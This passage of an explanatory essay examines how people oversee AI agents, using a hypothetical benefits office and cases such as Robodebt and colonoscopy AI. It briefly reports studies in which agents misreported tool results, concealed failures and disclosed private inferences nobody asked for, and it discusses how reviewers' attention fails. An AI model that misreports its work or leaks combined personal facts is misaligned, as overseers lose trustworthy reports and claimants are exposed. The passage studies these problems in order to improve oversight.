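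A caseworker who checks the citation will open the payslip and see £1,900. The number and the source are both correct, but the second agent's finding omits the doubt in the first agent's note. A vaguer sentence wouldn't help much. "Income varies and was recently above the limit" fits all the documents, but it still hides the question that somebody needs to answer.

Merging can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If four of the director's 12 documents take their figures from the same supplier's survey, she has nine independent sources at most. A citation check will still confirm all 12, so she may miss the overlap unless she notices that the same numbers keep coming up.

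Mitchell and colleagues describe failures between agents in much the same terms. One agent may fail to pass on information that another needs, or the other may fail to ask for it. Workflows that divide the job between planning, acting and evaluating can hide critical information before any person sees the result. The office could reduce this risk fairly easily by requiring each agent to pass on a list of unresolved doubts, word for word, and by sending no letter until the list is empty. This would only help with doubts that an agent had written down.

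### The agent's account and the trace

When the director asks how the agent reached its conclusion, she gets another piece of text from the model, which may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents misreported what a tool had returned, gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Their position paper gives no rates for these problems.

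If a search stops after 200 of 400 files and the agent writes that it reviewed them all, the trace should show the discrepancy. This makes the trace valuable for audits, but not all of it is equally trustworthy. Ordinary software records the tool calls and their results, but the model writes the reasoning stored with them, so the reasoning is another account by the agent even though it is part of the official record.

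The central question in a dispute that began in September 2026 is what such records can settle. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude agents, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Part of the system is a repeating stretch of DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial pattern behind a widely used gene-editing method. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

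In the search described in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read. The agents used 215.6 million tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Reading that much text would take one person more than five years of full-time work at the speed Wilmers and colleagues assumed.

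Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published the work but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafting papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on it. Anthropic answered that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre stopped using Claude anyway.

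In October Mestre told CNN that the two groups had "essentially the same finding". He didn't accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description implied.

The public evidence doesn't support the worry about training. Anthropic's denial is specific, and two groups searching similar data could easily find the same pattern. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

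Mestre's doubt about human direction is better supported. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. As Bot Mutiny points out, the company's technical report describes two phases. The first ran without human intervention and ended with the written reports. In the second, the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The announcement may describe the first phase fairly, but someone who read only the announcement would underestimate what people did afterwards.

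A complete trace would probably settle that question, since it would contain every prompt and instruction. It wouldn't show where the model's knowledge came from, because a trace begins when the agent starts work, after training. No citation could prove that nobody had seen the pattern before. Mestre's drafts were unpublished, so even a perfect search of the scientific literature would have missed them. Comparing his dated drafts with Anthropic's training records might resolve the matter, but neither is public.

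## Problems that no single interaction shows

Even if the benefits office had a complete trace of every interaction, and a reviewer checked all 10,000 a day without making a mistake, she could still miss problems. Suppose the office may spend £10,000 a day on emergency grants of up to £500. If its agents award 30 grants of £400 in one day, every grant is within the £500 limit, but the office has overspent by £2,000.

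A misread payslip is a *fault of a step*, because someone can find it by looking at one interaction and its inputs. The overspending is a *fault of the workflow*, because it comes from how the steps or cases add up, and each of them can pass inspection. Overspending is fairly easy to catch, since everyone knows to add up a budget. Other workflow faults are harder to catch because nobody has thought to check the combined result.

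### Harmless facts that reveal a secret

Harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined, which is known as the *mosaic effect*. Suppose a claimant asks the office to stop writing to her old address. Her child has changed schools in the middle of term, and her rent now goes to a charity. The agents have a good reason to look up each of these facts, and none of them means much alone. Together they suggest that she has left a violent partner and is living in a refuge. If he is still named on the claim, a helpful letter explaining the change could reveal this to him.

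Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, tested whether agents make this kind of mistake when nobody is attacking them. In their example, an employee asks an assistant to process a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant bill, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It then sends the employee's manager a report suggesting that the employee may be looking for another job.

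The researchers built 1,000 tasks, each requiring two to five tools. They counted a leak when the final answer disclosed a sensitive conclusion that the task didn't need and that no single tool had revealed. On average, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked in 88.6%. Privacy instructions in the prompt helped only a little. The tasks were synthetic, and each contained a secret for the model to find, so 88.6% is not an estimate of how often real assistants expose people. The results still suggest that models can connect facts very well and yet routinely disclose connections nobody asked for.

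A careful reviewer could have caught the expense report before it went out, because it stated the secret. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies leaks that are harder to catch. In the study, agents answered questions by searching a company's private files and the public web, while another model saw only the web searches and tried to infer private information from them. In one example, an agent searches twice for information about the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer called Lee's Market, then runs a search on another subject that includes the figure 15%. A reviewer could reasonably approve each search, but the model watching them can combine all three to work out the private fact that Lee's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020.

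Training agents only to do the research better made them leak more. When the researchers also penalised searches that revealed information, alone or in combination, one small model's leakage fell from 34.0% of tasks to 6.5%, and its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. An agent can therefore leak less and still be useful, but the researchers had to score the searches as a set to achieve this.

The pieces may also be spread across several agents. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, describe one agent that can match customer numbers to names, another that holds purchase records, and a third that holds insurance claims. By asking each a harmless question, an attacker learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. When each agent reasoned on its own about whether to answer, two of the models blocked only 31% to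 39% of sensitive requests. When the agents shared a record of their earlier answers and any one of them could veto a reply, they blocked 86% to 90%. Between 66% and 70% of harmless requests still succeeded, about as many as before.

This defence creates a privacy risk, because someone has to collect the pieces to notice that they fit together, and the collection may reveal more than anything the separate agents held. Overseers need activity logs, but Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that these logs can become such a collection when several workflows share the same components.

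### Access rules and stated purposes

Ordinary access rules work badly for combinations of data. If the office has 20 sources of data, it can write 20 rules about who may open each one. But there are 190 pairs of sources and more than a million ways to combine two or more, which is too many for anyone to write a rule for each.

Under the data protection principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Under *data minimisation*, it must use no more data than those purposes require. Both principles are easiest to apply when someone knows in advance what the work will involve. A caseworker who opens a bank statement to check a claimant's income can easily explain why, whereas an agent instructed to "resolve this claim" chooses its sources as it goes. CIANum, France's advisory council on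 AI and digital technology, argues in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) that the variety of tasks makes it harder to say exactly what an agent's use of data covers. It adds that users can rarely see why each exchange between agents was necessary.

In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns against stating a purpose for using personal data that is so broad it covers everything. It also warns that an agent might infer *special category data*, such as information about someone's health, while working on an unrelated task. Where agents interact across several systems, the ICO sees a risk of "compound loss of privacy", which may persist even if each organisation has done its best. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is early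 thinking and not formal guidance. However, the legal duties the report describes already apply.

The ICO's most practical advice is to give agents only the data and tools their tasks need. This would have helped with the expense report, since an assistant has no obvious need for someone's search history to process a restaurant bill. Limiting access also sharply reduces the number of possible combinations, with only 57 ways to combine six sources. But it can't solve the whole problem. In Qiao and colleagues' test, every necessary tool returned both information the task required and a piece of the secret, so removing the tool would have stopped the work.

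Agents could also ask narrower questions. In an example from the AEPD, an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. The benefits office could let an agent ask whether a claimant's income is over the limit without showing it her bank statements. That would protect her privacy, but a yes-or-no answer could hide the back pay that made her latest payslip misleading. The office may have to accept some risk of exposing claimants' private information to judge their claims fairly.

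### Patterns across cases

Unequal treatment can be just as hard to see in a single file. Suppose the agents may accept a late document if the claimant has a good reason. A sensible caseworker could decide many of these claims either way. The agents approve 70% of claims from one ethnic group and 66% from another.

A reviewer who reads 100 files from each group might find 70 approvals in one pile and 66 in the other. To judge whether the difference means anything, she needs the *standard error*, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance from one batch of files to the next. If n is the number of files from each group:

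standard error of the gap = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ n + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ n)

| Files from each group | Standard error | Size of the 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 points | 0.6 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 1.9 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 0.66 points | 6.1 standard errors |

With 100 files in each group, the gap is almost no evidence of unequal treatment, because chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time even if the agents treated both groups identically. With 10,000 files in each group, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 500 million tries. By then the agents have refused 400 more people in the second group than they would have at the first group's rate.

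Reading the 200 files more carefully wouldn't help, because each decision is defensible and the evidence is in the totals. Ordinary software can count 20,000 approvals and refusals almost instantly, and AI systems that read many traces might pick up subtler patterns. But the office has to wait for enough cases to arrive. If it decides 250 claims a day from each group, it needs 40 working days to reach 10,000 from each. The AEPD warns that errors spreading between agents could lead to thousands of biased decisions before anyone detects the problem.

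A large gap still wouldn't prove that the agents are unfair. One group might have higher incomes, so the office should compare people in similar circumstances, which leaves fewer files in each comparison. In 20 comparisons, it should expect about one gap to exceed two standard errors by chance. It also can't compare ethnic groups without some record of ethnicity, which is special category data, so an office that collects as little as possible about its claimants may be unable to find out whether it treats them equally.

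### Robodebt

The most damaging workflow fault may be a bad rule that a system applies to everyone. In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were overpaid benefits. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says that it "was not technically an AI system". It was simple automation, and its central calculation was simple division.

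The government had already spent years comparing benefit records with tax records. According to the overview of the later public inquiry, reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), a mismatch was then only a reason for a person to investigate. Compliance officers checked the files and made enquiries in about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. Robodebt automated the process and removed the manual check. Shortly before Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the lawyers' magazine LSJ reports. To keep checking every file at that rate, the department would have needed about 52 times as many officers.

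Dividing a person's annual income evenly across fortnights was called *income averaging*. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and receives benefits for the other half. He correctly reports that he earned nothing while on benefits. The tax office records his income for the year as A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight he claimed benefits. The tax record is accurate, the division is correct, and the letter demanding money matches the result. A reviewer who checked only that each step followed its instructions would approve every step.

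Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose writer prepared an expert report for the inquiry, puts the share of casual workers whose pay varied between pay periods at around 53%.

The inquiry, a Royal Commission with wide powers, found that averaging as the department used it did not give accurate results or comply with the law, as summarised in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, it also identified the removal of human intervention as "a key factor" in the harm. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that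 the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful.

### The staff who noticed

Unlike the 4-point gap in approvals, the flaw in Robodebt could be found in a single file. An officer who knew the benefit rules and opened the man's file would have seen that he had no income while he was claiming. Some careful case reviewers did notice the flaw.

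The Robodebt Royal Commission's list of exhibits includes emails about concerns from January 2016, months before the online system began. DSS's press release *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour* says that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors about inaccuracies that year. Early in 2017 she wrote to the secretary of her department. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* reports that she warned that the secretary was being "misled" about averaging and that the government was raising debts that didn't exist. Nobody acted on the warning, and Taylor resigned that July.

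Like Anna in the benefits office, Taylor could see the fault but had no power to stop it. In the month Taylor resigned, a senior tax official also asked the department for assurance about how it was using the tax office's data, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

The tribunals that heard appeals had power only over the cases in front of them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-level decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Correcting individual cases could not have kept up, since a tribunal cancelling one person's debt every working day would have needed about 1,500 years to get through the 381,000 people who wrongly paid.

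So the objection shows that case review can discover a bad rule, but not that it will get the rule changed. The rule will change only if someone with authority over it hears about the cases and treats them as evidence against it. Removing the manual check also made discovery less likely, because fewer people like Taylor opened the files.

Several of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) address this gap. The commission recommended that managers review and respond to feedback from frontline staff, and that there be a system for bringing tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues to senior officials. It also recommended legal advice on the entire data exchange process between the tax office and the benefits agency.

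## What happens to people who review at volume

Colleen Taylor saw what was wrong with Robodebt because she opened the files and knew the benefit rules. An office that hires people to check its AI agents presumably wants people like her. But checking hundreds of finished findings a day, nearly all of them correct, is a different job from working on claims, and people do it badly in fairly predictable ways.

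AI companies tend to make oversight sound easy. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI telling users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before important actions and the user can stop it at any time. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this gives the user causal power, but she may still fail to notice when she needs to use it.

### Rare errors and the decision threshold

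*Signal detection theory* describes how people decide whether the thing they are looking for is there. Suppose a caseworker flags every finding she thinks is wrong. Her *hit rate* is the share of wrong findings she flags, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct findings she flags. Her *decision threshold* is how suspicious a finding has to look before she flags it. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more wrong findings but also flags more correct ones.

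Imagine scoring how suspicious each finding looks to her. Correct findings score 0 on average and wrong ones score 3, and the scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is:

threshold = 1.5 + ln(correct findings ÷ wrong findings) ÷ 3

The 1.5 is the midpoint between the two averages, and ln is the natural logarithm. The rarer the wrong findings, the higher the threshold.

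| Share of findings that are wrong | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 4% | 2.6 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 49% | 0.1% |

The caseworker is equally good at telling correct findings from wrong ones in every row. Suppose 20 of the day's 500 findings are wrong. With a threshold of 1.5, she catches about 19 of them but also flags 32 correct findings. With a threshold of 2.6, she flags only two or three correct findings but misses about seven wrong ones. Her total mistakes fall from 33 to nine.

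This would be sensible if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, but a miss may leave someone without her home, while a false alarm only means that the office checks the file again. To account for the difference, we can multiply the ratio inside the logarithm by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 24 times as bad, the best threshold returns to 1.5, even though only 4% of the findings are wrong.

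People seem to raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Trained professionals have the same problem. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, describes an experiment in which Wolfe's team slipped 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same 100 scans in one sitting. Wolfe warned against treating the 30% as a measure of the radiologists' skill and said the important result was the gap between the two figures.

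A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a caseworker who often catches misread payslips may still miss the one claimant a month whose back pay the agents counted as income.

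The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms. A second signature on each of the benefits office's letters may therefore not solve the problem.

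### Watching a machine that is usually right

People may miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, rather than because they have a high threshold for reporting one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, telling caseworkers to be more suspicious will only help those who are still paying attention.

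In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at factory operators whose remaining job was to watch an automatic system and take over if it failed. She cited studies of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, which suggested that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm could monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers could also make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

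The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to a caseworker. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in the classic vigilance experiments were looking for brief signals, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A benefit claim also stays on the screen, so the caseworker can reread the payslip, provided she realises that she wasn't concentrating the first time.

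Bainbridge also worried that people lose skills they don't use. Automated plants in her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and she feared the next generation would never acquire the same skills. Operators also had to take over when something unusual went wrong, which required more skill than normal running. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

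### Approval requests

An agent that asks permission for each action gives its user frequent requests to review, rather than a rare event to watch for. After approving a hundred harmless requests, she may approve the next without reading it, which is called approval fatigue. She may also show automation bias, which means trusting the agent more than her own reading of the evidence. This can happen on the first request of the day, before she is tired. Seeing the agent's answer first makes both problems worse, since people tend to stay close to the first answer they see.

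Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, a figure that helped prompt Anthropic to add an automatic mode. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were fine, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. In the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would approve 96% of the findings. To know whether a real reviewer is paying attention, the office needs to know what share of the wrong findings she catches (her hit rate).

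Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

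Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is evidence against the idea that people simply stop paying attention, but it is weakened because many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. Users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user had already received enough help in another 7%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

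People were less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably hardest to find. Among tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none. One reason for the gap is that long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve one by one.

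Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but research on rare targets suggests the same thing. Anthropic also expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, which is probably true of housing benefit.

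### The shortcuts that developers take

Usage data can't show what someone was thinking when she pressed "approve". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents at work, most of them several times a week. They found four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting rules before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.
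- *Co-planning* means agreeing on a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking the result afterwards.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it in real time. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time trying to understand how the program worked for a change as small as a font size. They also felt they had to reread everything whenever the agent fixed a mistake, in case it had changed something else. A caseworker who rereads in the same way, and sends back a file that takes five minutes to read three times, will spend 20 minutes reading it.

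To cope, the developers took four shortcuts, and a caseworker could easily take the same ones. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, but an agent can plan to read every payslip and then skip one. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though there may be no test for a case like back pay. They skimmed the output for anything odd instead of reading it through. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in the programming language Go a month after learning it and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

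The last shortcut is the most worrying because reviewers rely on it when they are least able to spot a mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts in general as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to check. This is fair for a prototype that nobody depends on, and several developers did relax their checks for prototypes, but at least one still read every line of code that other people relied on.

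Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks would presumably make the shortcuts more tempting.

### Whether people lose their skills

According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), people stay competent to oversee AI by practising the work that it now does for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

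Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in late 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

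The number of colonoscopies at the centres rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with and without AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

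With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 22.4% without it in the same period and 28.4% before the tool was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But a change in the patients or the workload could have lowered both of the later rates. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

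A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

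| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Their results afterwards are less certain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. By then they also had more than a year of extra practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

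The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. That would be good news for a hospital whose system breaks down. It would help the benefits office less, because the office has no plans to remove its agents and its caseworkers would stay in the same position as the Polish doctors.

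Neither study tested people who had never learned to do the job unaided. Even the least experienced Norwegians had done 100 colonoscopies. A caseworker who joins the office after the agents are introduced may never decide a claim from start to finish, and Bainbridge worried about this generation. Direct evidence of skill loss is still limited, even among doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found it only in the Polish study.

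### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine these worries into a general argument:

1. Overseeing agents takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the work.
2. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves.
3. Agents take over the work and leave people to approve it.
4. So the longer people oversee agents, the less able they become to do it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. AI companies train their models partly on signals such as whether users approve of an agent's actions. A tired overseer approves a confident, easy-to-skim plan without checking it, and the company counts this as a success. Training then produces more such plans, which are even easier to approve without reading. This loop is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

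They recommend six groups of remedies, which a benefits office could apply quite directly.

| Remedy | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The caseworker records her own decision before she sees the agents' |
| Decision design | She reviews a whole claim at once instead of 20 separate steps |
| Behavioural monitoring | The office checks whether she is getting faster while approving just as much |
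| Training and exercises | She regularly decides claims without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks and rotates between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody sets her a target for the number of claims she clears |

The last remedy would have ruled out Cigna's monthly scorecards. Behavioural monitoring, which can include planting known errors, is the riskiest remedy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge staff. A caseworker who knows that the office tracks her reading time can also inflate it by leaving the file open when she isn't reading.

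The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives users something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The reply is reasonable, but the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users gives the objection some support.

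Others say that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read the explanation, and that a wrong explanation can increase her trust. Their objection seems right for tools that give her more to read, but a tool that stops the agents from making the error doesn't depend on her attention.

The most ambitious objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, and that current rules require oversight anyway. Companies also can't rely on users' approval to make systems reliable, because users tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers even when those answers make them less careful.

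### What a reviewer adds when the AI is more accurate

A reviewer's judgement can be in doubt even when the agents make mistakes. Bainbridge noticed that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check it. If human judgement isn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to tell which ones are acceptable. She called this checking an "impossible task".

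This goes a little too far, because a person who is less accurate than the agents can still make different mistakes. Suppose the agents get 4% of 500 claims wrong, and a caseworker who decides the same claims without seeing their findings gets 10% wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to theirs, she and the agents will disagree on about 66 claims. The agents will be wrong on about 18 of these, and she will be wrong on about 48.

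If the reviewer's decision is always final, the office makes 50 mistakes a day instead of the 20 it would make without her. But if someone carefully checks the 66 cases where she and the AI disagree and gets them all right, only two mistakes remain, the ones where both were wrong. The reviewer is valuable here because her disagreements with the AI show the office which cases to check.

In practice the gain would be smaller. A confusing file is likely to confuse both the caseworker and the agents, and if she reads their finding first, she will probably agree with too many of their mistakes. Her review may also slow the work without improving it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

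The Norwegian trial is a useful test of whether a person and an AI do better together. The AI helped the less experienced doctors find more polyps but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. The trial didn't measure how well the AI would have done alone, so it doesn't show what the doctors added.

There is better reason to think that people still catch serious problems. The radiologists in Wolfe's experiment found 70% of cancer cases even when cancer was rare. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study in which developers' revisions improved agents' fixes for critical bugs. People can also know things that the agent doesn't. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing context or a correction. A caseworker who has just spoken to a claimant may know that the claimant's hours have been cut, even if the agents read her payslips correctly.

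The difficulty is the time it takes to get an independent opinion. At 20 minutes a claim, deciding all 500 without looking at the agents' findings would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 caseworkers, not counting the time needed to examine disagreements. The office could do this for some claims, but it would have to choose which ones.

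## Sending only some cases to a person

If the office can make an independent decision on only some claims, it has to choose which ones. *Escalation* means passing selected cases to a person for judgement and letting the rest go ahead without it. Ideally, the office would escalate the cases where a person would change the result and the change would matter. Nobody knows which those are until someone has looked, so the office has to rely on *triggers*, signs that a case probably deserves attention.

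| Trigger | Example in the benefits office | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The finding would stop a family's rent | A sum that looks small to the office may be large to the claimant |
| Irreversibility | An agent is about to delete the only copy of a letter | Some actions only look reversible |
| The AI's own uncertainty | The search agent rates its reading of a payslip at 60% | An agent can be confident and wrong |
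| Novelty | No earlier claimant was paid in this way | A familiar-looking file can contain an unfamiliar problem |
| A fixed rule | Every refusal goes to a caseworker | Nobody wrote a rule for this case |

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends a similar list for agents: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits the user has set.

Irreversibility may be the most useful trigger, because it shows whether the office could still repair a mistake. Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, would let agents read files freely, log any change that someone can undo, and require approval for permanent deletions and payments. Ou cites an experiment in which asking people to confirm just before irreversible steps cut task time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it to confirming every step or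 only the last one. The office also has to consider consequences outside the software, since it can restart a stopped payment with one click but can't undo an eviction that the missed payment caused.

Some companies rely on the AI to flag its own uncertainty. The security company Huntress told SiliconANGLE (2026) that its investigating agent passes a case to human analysts when it isn't confident in its findings. In Anthropic research summarised by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But an agent can't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. When the third agent compares an income of £1,900 with a limit of £1,800, it has no reason to be unsure, because the note about back pay disappeared one step earlier.

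A fixed rule would catch that mistake if it sent every stopped payment to a caseworker, regardless of the agents' assessment. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing such checkpoints into the application's specification and having separate software enforce them, so that they don't depend on the agents restraining themselves.

### Coverage and error

*Selective classification* means letting a system decide the cases it is most sure of and hand over the rest. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea back to work by Chow in 1970. Two numbers describe how well it works:

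coverage = cases decided automatically ÷ all cases

risk = wrong decisions among those cases ÷ cases decided automatically

Suppose the agents give each of the day's 500 claims a confidence score, and 20 of their findings are wrong. The office sends the least confident claims to caseworkers, who spend 20 minutes on each. With invented but reasonable figures, the trade might look like this:

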